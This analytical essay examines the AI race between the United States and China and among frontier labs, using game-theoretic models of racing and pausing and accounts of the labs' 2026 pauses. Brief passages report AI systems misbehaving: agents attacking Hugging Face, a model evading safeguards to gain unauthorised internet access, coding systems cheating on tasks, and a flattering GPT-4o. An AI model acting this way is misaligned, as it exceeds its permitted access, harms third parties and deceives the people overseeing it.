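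How a government uses scarce computing power would be better evidence of its aims. A government racing for AGI would probably concentrate its best chips on a few very large training runs, while a follower would spread them across factories, public services and the armed forces. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, cited in the RAND collection, have distinguished five separate AI races between the two countries, so the two governments may be trying hardest to win different ones.

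### What would a lead be worth?

To set a benchmark, we can assume that both governments mainly want security. In Glaser's theory, the rational policy then depends on relative power, the balance between attack and defence, and what each side knows about the other's motives. For AI, we also need to include the risk to the builder. Weapons seldom destroy the country that builds them, but an AI system that escaped control might harm its builder as well as the rival.

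The case for racing is strongest if the first country with AGI could dominate the others. Fearon, who argued for a benchmark in 1998, doubts that it could. Nuclear weapons allow a weak state to destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's, but its weapons make it very dangerous for either to invade. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in one attack, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

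Such an attack would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. If the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all (0.99 to the power of 200). To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a chance of about 99.95 per cent against each. The chances would not be independent, since one breakthrough in tracking might expose every submarine. But the defender could respond with decoys, or by moving submarines to inland lakes. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop smuggled bombs.

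Fearon's conclusion that AGI "will not" end mutual nuclear vulnerability is firmer than his arguments, which mostly show that an attacker could not be confident of success. Lieber and Press, who think technology can make a safe arsenal vulnerable, would probably be less sure. Fearon also accepts that AGI could bring smaller but still serious advantages, such as helping China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If AGI temporarily weakened a country's nuclear deterrent, efforts to restore it could themselves be dangerous.

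A lead might also be short. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time and to be unsure how far ahead anyone is. Fearon adds that a brilliant weapon design is useless until factories can make it and soldiers have learned to use it. This would favour the country that reorganised its industry best, which might not be the one that reached AGI first.

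Mueller mainly argues that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. If Chinese leaders expected an American victory to be decisive, they might attack American data centres or sabotage chip plants first. Mueller compares this fear to Japan's desperation in 1941. He thinks that governments can usually deter a large attack, because its source would be obvious, but that covert sabotage is harder to deter. A rational American government therefore has to consider what Chinese leaders believe about AGI, even if it thinks they are wrong.

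### Attack, inspection and secrecy

Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defender in conventional war, because attacking troops have to cross open ground while better sensors and weapons search for them. In cyber warfare, a state that fears a rival has secretly broken into its systems could see any complicated operation as riskier. But if only one side could find and remove such intrusions, it might gain a large temporary advantage. If defence has the advantage, falling somewhat behind is less dangerous and the security dilemma is milder.

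Arms control is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. According to Vaynman and Volpe, AI falls into a "dead zone" where military and civilian uses look alike and are present throughout the economy. A program that organises deliveries for a shop can also organise supplies for an army. Nuclear inspectors can visit a few specialised sites without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. AI inspectors might have to examine algorithms, training data and how a country uses its systems, which would expose military and commercial secrets. A government that wants an agreement could therefore still have good reason to refuse inspections.

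Sarah Kreps, the collection's first contributor, is more hopeful. She thinks outsiders could follow AI development by tracking computing power and energy use and by auditing hardware. The two papers are partly about different agreements. Inspectors enforcing a ban on military AI alone would have to distinguish it from civilian AI, whereas a limit on the size of all training runs would only require them to find the large ones. This limit would be easier to verify, but both countries would also have to give up civilian benefits.

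Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI, when states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore thinks faster development could be safer than a long wait. She also thinks AGI could help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate.

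Her argument assumes that governments will be able to observe rivals' test results and the scale of their training. But she concedes that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. If racing makes both sides more secretive, it could make the dangerous period shorter but more dangerous. Her evidence supports openness more strongly than it supports speed.

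Openness can also reduce safety. Roussel and colleagues build on a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which competitors who know too much about a rival's progress spend less on safety. A government that learns its rival is only a month behind may decide to skip tests. It would be more useful to know whether a rival is willing to stop, or how dangerous the systems are, than to know who is ahead.

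### Models of a race between states

Roussel and colleagues built one of the newest formal models of such a race to ask when pausing would be in a state's own interest. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe.

Each of two states chooses to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states *C*, so if *C* is 4, a disaster is four times as bad as a safe win is good. State *i*, facing state *j*, expects:

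*P*(win) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*]

Here *s* is the chance that a state avoids disaster if it wins, which is 0.85 if it races and 1 if it pauses, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a little extra speed makes a large difference to who wins.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6, so a state then does better to pause if its rival pauses. If its rival races, it does better to pause only when *C* is above 8.9.

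Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. The model's formulas give these thresholds for equally capable states:

| *W* | σ | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If Fearon is right that a lead in AGI would not be decisive, *W* is lower and a pause becomes easier to sustain.

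The results change when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader should then pause if its rival pauses, and even if its rival races when *C* is above about 1. The state that is behind should race unless *C* is above 3.7. When *C* is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and its rival races, but the leader still wins about two times in three.

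This counts against claiming both that the United States is far ahead and that it has no room for caution. The objection is not conclusive, because the model has only one round, and a real leader that paused might lose its advantage over several years. The model also suggests that chip controls, by widening the American lead, can give the United States more room for caution but also give China more reason to take risks to catch up.

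*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern among people playing a simplified race. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and some players chose it even when the risk to themselves was high. This suggests that competition can produce unsafe choices even when nobody underestimates the danger. But the players were not governments and were not risking a real catastrophe, so we can infer little from the experiment about how large the effect would be between states.

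The "pause" in the model of Roussel and colleagues is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium, because one state still wins safely when both choose it. The 15 per cent risk is Roussel and colleagues' estimate, based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. They leave out false beliefs and domestic politics, so their model provides a benchmark but does not explain what governments do.

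Some argue that governments have taken loss of control more seriously since 2023, and cite international summits and new AI safety institutes as evidence. But these steps do not show that a government would be willing to pause, because it can fund safety research with little effect on its position in the race.

Other models reach different conclusions mainly because they give states different goals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, which leaves out the harm from an accident. Safety work slows progress, so both states do as little of it as they can. This prisoner's dilemma follows from the paper's assumption that governments put relative power above safety.

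*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical states that learn to make AGI safer over time, so each must weigh the added safety of waiting against the danger that the other will launch first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that accumulate during the race, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

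### Prudence, error or domestic pressure

The American effort may be a rational response to a dangerous environment. This explanation assumes that the government is racing for security, has good reason to think China is racing too, and cannot reliably check whether China has stopped. If the explanation is right, the government should be willing to slow down once verification improves or once it has good evidence that China is only following the United States. It should also support research on verification, since it would prefer a mutual pause.

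Trump's rejection of any global regulation doesn't fit this well. A government trapped by distrust has little reason to rule out limits that would also bind its rival. In the same speech, Trump called AI almost entirely positive, with some bad elements that needed care. This suggests that his estimate of *C* is fairly low. If so, racing could be rational by his own estimates, and the question is whether the evidence supports them.

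Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence is mistaken even on its own assumptions. Supporters of a race tend to assume that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that if both assumptions are true, a race would increase the risk of war between great powers, since a rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack. They add that a race would make loss of control more likely and could undermine liberal democracy. They therefore see the situation as a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

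Their argument complements Fearon's. If the prize is not decisive, states have less reason to run large risks for it, and if it is decisive, a rival may fight to stop anyone from winning it. But this does not show that the United States should stop alone if it has good grounds to expect China to race. Someone could also think the prize is valuable enough to race for but not decisive enough to start a war over.

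The mistake might instead be about the rival. If China is a fast follower, the United States is racing against a country that is waiting to copy it, and an American slowdown would probably slow China too. As with the missile gap, to show that officials reasoned badly, a historian would have to compare their belief about China with the intelligence they had.

A domestic-distortion explanation also uses the country's security as the benchmark for policy, but attributes departures from it to a group that profits from the race. Mueller points out that companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do, because this attracts investment, and that the US government has relatively little influence on people's expectations. This is evidence of a motive for threat inflation, but showing that threat inflation changed policy would require tracing a decision to the companies'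 claims.

Export controls are a useful test of whether security or profit drives policy, because the two often conflict. A government moved mainly by fear of China should restrict advanced chips even if American manufacturers lose sales, while one moved mainly by the manufacturers should find reasons to let them sell. The evidence so far is mixed. Washington tightened the rules in November, but Bessent had complained about delays at the Commerce Department in restricting some Nvidia chips. Trump also put off tougher limits, and when reporters asked about the divisions in his administration, he said it was unwise to insult China just before a visit. The exemption for American companies might reflect lobbying or a belief that the government can supervise them more easily.

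Not all domestic interests push towards a faster race. A chip manufacturer gains from selling to China, while an AI developer may gain if the government treats China as a threat and pays for more computing power.

Public opinion gives another standard. A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, cites a Pew survey of February 2026 in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. The present pace looks like a distortion if it is judged by the typical voter's preferences. But people who want AI to advance more slowly may still not want the United States to slow down alone.

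If Trump values leadership for its own sake, as a matter of status, racing could be a sensible way to get it. An offer that protected American security but required an equal position with China would help to distinguish this motive from a desire for security. A government should be willing to accept the offer if it wanted only security, but might refuse if it wanted status.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

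The model of Roussel and colleagues can show why the correct explanation matters. Suppose the two states are equal, *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and *C* is 4. The expected payoffs to one state are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| State races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

The state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 31 per cent likely to pause. If it races, any of the explanations could account for this, but they require different remedies.

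If the evidence puts the chance of a rival pause at 20 per cent, the state is right to race. Warning its leaders about the dangers of AI will not help, because they already accept that *C* is 4. They need better evidence that the rival will pause, for example from monitoring large computing centres.

Suppose the leaders wrongly believe that *C* is 1. If the rival pauses, they expect 0.57 from racing and 0.50 from pausing too. They will race even if inspectors prove that the rival has paused, so verification alone will not help. The remedy is to correct their estimate of the danger through independent testing and shared evidence about accidents.

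Finally, suppose the leaders judge everything correctly but gain something for themselves by racing, such as support from industry. If that gain is worth more to them than 0.30, they will race even if they are certain that the rival will pause. Neither inspections nor better risk estimates will change their choice. Such a country needs measures that reduce the influence of groups that benefit from racing, such as threat assessments by people with no financial stake in the result, and rules that require officials and advisers to disclose their interests.

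A wrong diagnosis can do harm in either direction. If campaigners mistake justified distrust for an error and persuade one state to pause alone, that state's expected payoff is −0.31 instead of −0.18 when its rival races. If officials mistake an error for prudence and keep racing against a rival that would have paused, their state's expected payoff is 0.20 instead of 0.50, and both countries face a 12 per cent chance of disaster that a mutual pause would have avoided. The second mistake does more harm in this example because *C* is high. With a lower *C*, pausing alone could be the worse mistake.

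Vaynman and Volpe mainly propose changing the environment in which states compete. The leading states and companies would form a "cartel" that makes military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for instance by requiring separate hardware or special safety features. They cite the example of long-range missiles and space rockets, which the superpowers deployed in similar ways in the 1960s. The two became easy to tell apart after governments moved missiles into remote underground silos and kept space rockets above ground.

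The proposal could make some arms agreements possible, but it would do little about an accident in a civilian laboratory. It would also be a poor remedy for domestic distortion, because if companies are pushing the government to race, a cartel could give them more influence over the rules.

Mueller addresses beliefs more directly, advising the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. But he says the government has less influence over expectations than the companies do. Correcting beliefs about AGI may therefore also require institutional changes, such as a trusted public body that tests companies' claims.

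The measures that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 mostly help to prevent misunderstanding. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and sharing test methods might narrow the two governments' disagreement about how dangerous advanced systems are. But neither measure would let a government check whether its rival had paused development, or weaken any domestic group that profits from the race.

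Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a policy that depends less on a correct diagnosis. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however the race develops, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This would reduce the harm from falling behind, and so the harm from pausing alone by mistake. It would do much less to reduce *C*, because these preparations wouldn't help a country survive an accident that kills everyone.

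## The race among companies that build frontier AI

A few private companies would have to carry out any pause between the United States and China, because they build the most capable systems. These "frontier" labs also race with one another. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said the race should slow down, but all four companies were still racing.

### What a lab's benchmark would be

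The argument for a benchmark applies to companies with little change. Most shareholders want profit, which makes a company's goal look easier to specify than a country's, but a lab's founders and staff may want other things, and its investors may disagree with its managers. Someone who owns shares in every lab gains nothing when one takes customers from another, so they should prefer a slower race than any one lab's chief executive would.

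A choice that is good for one lab can be bad for the labs as a group and for the public. Suppose three labs are each worth 100 units, and one can release a model early by skipping a test. The early release earns it 5 units, 4 of them taken from its rivals, and adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would destroy all three companies. The lab gains 5 and expects to lose 1, so by its own benchmark it should skip the test. The three labs together gain only 1 and expect to lose 3, so they would want a rule against skipping it. If the disaster would also cost the public 5,000 units, the expected public loss is 50, far more than the lab gains. The release may therefore be reckless by the public's benchmark, but calling it reckless doesn't explain why the lab did it, because the lab judged its own gains and losses correctly.

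### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Most formal work on the subject goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

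A team values a safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But if it would have won anyway, it has made its own system more dangerous, and so it loses ε/*n* on average. This gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), and the teams settle there, or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

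Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 3:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

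More rivals raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Yet cutting safety still improves its chances of winning as much as before. Enmity also raises the risk because it makes losing worse.

The effect of information is less obvious. Suppose everyone can see that the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader sets its safety at *s*, the second team can overtake only by setting its own at *s* − Δ, and winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. The leader can therefore deter its rival from trying to overtake by lowering its own safety to Δ/*e*, which makes the two options worth the same to the rival. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. A leader that could not see how close its rival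 was would not know it had to cut safety that far.

There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. When capability and enmity both matter little, it can also be safer if every team knows all the capabilities than if each knows only its own.

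In the model, five rational and fully informed teams produce a 54 per cent chance of disaster when *e* is 1, even though none of them makes a mistake. When *e* is 0.1, the chance is only 8 per cent. So the risk depends heavily on how much worse a lab's leaders think a disaster would be than a rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which adapts the model to companies, suggests that a firm may prefer a rival's win if coming first is not a great advantage, or if a disaster would damage the economy it depends on. A windfall clause is a promise to share out exceptionally large profits, which would make losing the race less bad for a firm.

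### What newer models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need many rounds of work to finish, and those who follow safety procedures have higher costs and move more slowly. More profitable strategies spread, so the model explains unsafe development by selection, as Waltz's theory explains the behavior of states. Selection is more plausible for companies than for states, since investors can abandon a slow company within months. But in the basic version of the model, an accident harms only the careless developer, so the model is a poor fit for disasters that affect everyone.

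*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. Among the patterns the paper compares, only racing is stable when the danger is low. When the danger is high, only pacing is stable, meaning the leading firm waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both are stable, as in a stag hunt.

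Suppose two firms' profits would grow at about 20 per cent a year if both raced, but 10 per cent if both moved only as fast as safety work allowed. Slowing down together is then more profitable if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to more than about 10 per cent a year. Even firms that don't care about the public could therefore want to slow down, although each might still be tempted to cheat.

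Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can conceal its best systems until it releases them is more tempted to cheat, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. When firms can see each other's progress and keep adjusting their speed, they can punish a rival that speeds up. Teams that choose only once don't have that option, which explains why this finding seems to contradict the older result that information is dangerous.

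In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much competition shortens the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. This rule is a benchmark only for the labs as a group, because it leaves out customers and losses outside the companies.

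Gan separates two reasons for the difference. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each hopes to take the commercial prize from the others. In his main case, competition for the prize accounts for most of the difference. He also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. But if every lab immediately published what it learned about building more capable systems, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule.

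The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. The strength of the contest is a bigger problem for using the model to explain the race. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then works out how strong the contest would have to be to make that choice rational. At that speed, a month's delay would remove about eleven times as much danger as a lab that ignored the prize would require before accepting the delay. He attributes the difference to the contest. But if real labs go that fast partly because their leaders underestimate the danger, this calculation would wrongly count their error as competition.

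### Corner-cutting before 2026

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argued in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition was already making labs less careful. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did. Outside testers had a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

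Brundage argues that the labs' improvement at testing does not fully explain why it became quicker. If it did, they would have fixed more of the known or easily found problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems from several companies cheated on the problems people gave them.

These cases show that labs released flawed products, but not that competition was the reason, because a lab with no rivals might also do so to save money. The withdrawal of GPT-4o may even be evidence that cutting corners was not OpenAI's best choice. If longer testing would have caught the problem cheaply, the company would have served its own goals better by testing longer.

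Brundage also notes that AI companies often distrust each other, and that some define themselves as safer, less ideological or more transparent than their rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would correspond to a high value of *e*. A lab that believes only it can be trusted with powerful AI may cut its own safety precautions to keep others from winning. Brundage proposes common standards as a remedy, with ways to verify compliance and rewards for taking part.

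### The pauses and appeals of 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic moved away from unilateral restraint. In January, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the dangers of AI. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, interpreted the essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

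The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists, appeared in July. It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

Siegler (2026) thought in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August the frontier had gone quiet without any formal agreement, like a motor race under a caution flag. Some of this quiet was involuntary. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the government made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

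That summer, while OpenAI was testing a large group of its AI agents, they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which it said hurt its competitive position. Reuters later reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

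Amodei's position had changed by 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a more capable group of agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He left limits on speed to a later step that all the labs in democratic countries would take together. He wrote that coordination would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

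Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's reply did not support any specific policy. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

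On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the postponement (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

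Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also wanted common standards, so that companies that spend more time on safety do not lose out to faster ones.

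### Would a lab slow down if its rivals did?

One explanation of the race is that going as fast as possible is each lab's best choice whatever the others do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a catastrophe would hurt every competitor, whoever caused it, so the risk doesn't affect a competitor's choice between launching first and letting a rival launch. This argument holds only if the danger is the same either way, so it fails if the lab that waits would build a safer system or if its rival would have waited too.

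The pauses of 2026 contradict the simplest version of this explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held something back without a promise that the others would do the same. But the pauses were short, and each may have served the company that made it. OpenAI had lost control of agents that attacked another business, and a second attack might have brought lawsuits or strict new laws. The pauses show that a lab can be better off moving more slowly than it could, but not that any lab would give up a year of progress while its rivals went on.

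A different explanation is that each lab would slow down if it could be sure the others would too. The clauses Brundage found, which let labs relax their safeguards if rivals do, fit this explanation well, as does the difference between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants the law to require. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Amodei proposed an initial legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's voluntary period is 14 days. If a company thought the longer wait was worthwhile whatever its rivals did, it could have adopted it at once.

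The call for a law is weaker evidence that a lab would slow down if it were only assured that its rivals would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would also want a rule that binds everyone, even though it would break a promise to slow down. To tell the two situations apart, one would have to see how a lab responds when its rivals visibly slow down but could speed up again. Embedded evaluators would make that test possible if they could report how fast a lab was developing AI as well as whether it followed its safety rules.

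The labs' failure to reach an agreement does not show that they prefer to race, because American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to delay new products could look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of prosecution may discourage labs from cooperating on safety even when cooperation would clearly be beneficial. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies this argument to the coordinated and verified pause that Anthropic suggested. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

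An agreement among American labs would also leave out their Chinese rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. If he means this, assurance from OpenAI alone might persuade Anthropic to wait a few months but not a few years.

### Have the leaders misjudged the danger or the prize?

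The labs may instead be racing because their leaders are wrong about what they stand to gain or lose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about states, argues that racers may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. A lab that overlooked this effect could think it was in a prisoner's dilemma even though its own speed was one reason its rivals would not slow down.

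Amodei says he changed his mind between January and September in response to new evidence. He also says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. If he is right, a lab could have raced in 2023 and slowed down in 2026 without misjudging anything in either year.

Anthropic's repairs are better evidence of a mistake. UA.News reports that the company fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities as part of its safety work. If many of them were serious and easy to find, Anthropic had probably spent too little on security even by its own standards, because the theft of its models would hurt Anthropic first. The number alone is not enough to show this, since large software systems contain many trivial flaws. A historian would want to know what Anthropic's security staff had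 asked for and why managers refused.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, some players took more risks when they were behind. They may have panicked, or they may have had good reason to gamble. Which explanation is right depends on how much risk was worth taking from that position.

The race is also harder to explain as a rational choice if the labs believe the danger is very large. Leaders who think a disaster might kill everyone should much prefer a rival's safe success to a disaster, so *e* should be low and they should take few risks. If they race hard anyway, they may expect the rival to be much more careless than they are. If every lab expects this of the others, at least one of them is wrong.

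### Why the companies' stated motives settle little

Either fear of AI or a wish to protect a lead would make a chief executive call for a slower race. Commentators quickly suggested motives other than fear for Amodei's September essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that it was marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, though he chooses to take Amodei at his word. He also thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs that have done most to promote limits. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

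Commercial interest predicts some of the positions company leaders took. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, saw no need for a joint slowdown. But Musk, whose company was also behind, supported Amodei.

Restraint can also benefit a company commercially. Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. UA.News cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that slowing down helps the labs financially because each new model costs much more than the last and investors want to see a route to profit.

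What a lab gives up is better evidence than what it says, but is often hard to measure. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges unsettled some of the labs' customers, which suggests that the labs gave up something real by making them. But Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have welcomed the delay, but a broker had also recommended the shares that day, and an important share index had added the company.

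The end of the delay may be more informative. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its security progress by January. If Anthropic waits longer while OpenAI and Google train larger models, it will be hard to argue that racing is its best choice whatever its rivals do. If it resumes with the security work unfinished because a rival has moved ahead, lack of assurance will look like a stronger explanation, although a lab that always preferred to race would do the same. If it resumes on time with the work complete, outsiders will learn little about how much it would sacrifice.
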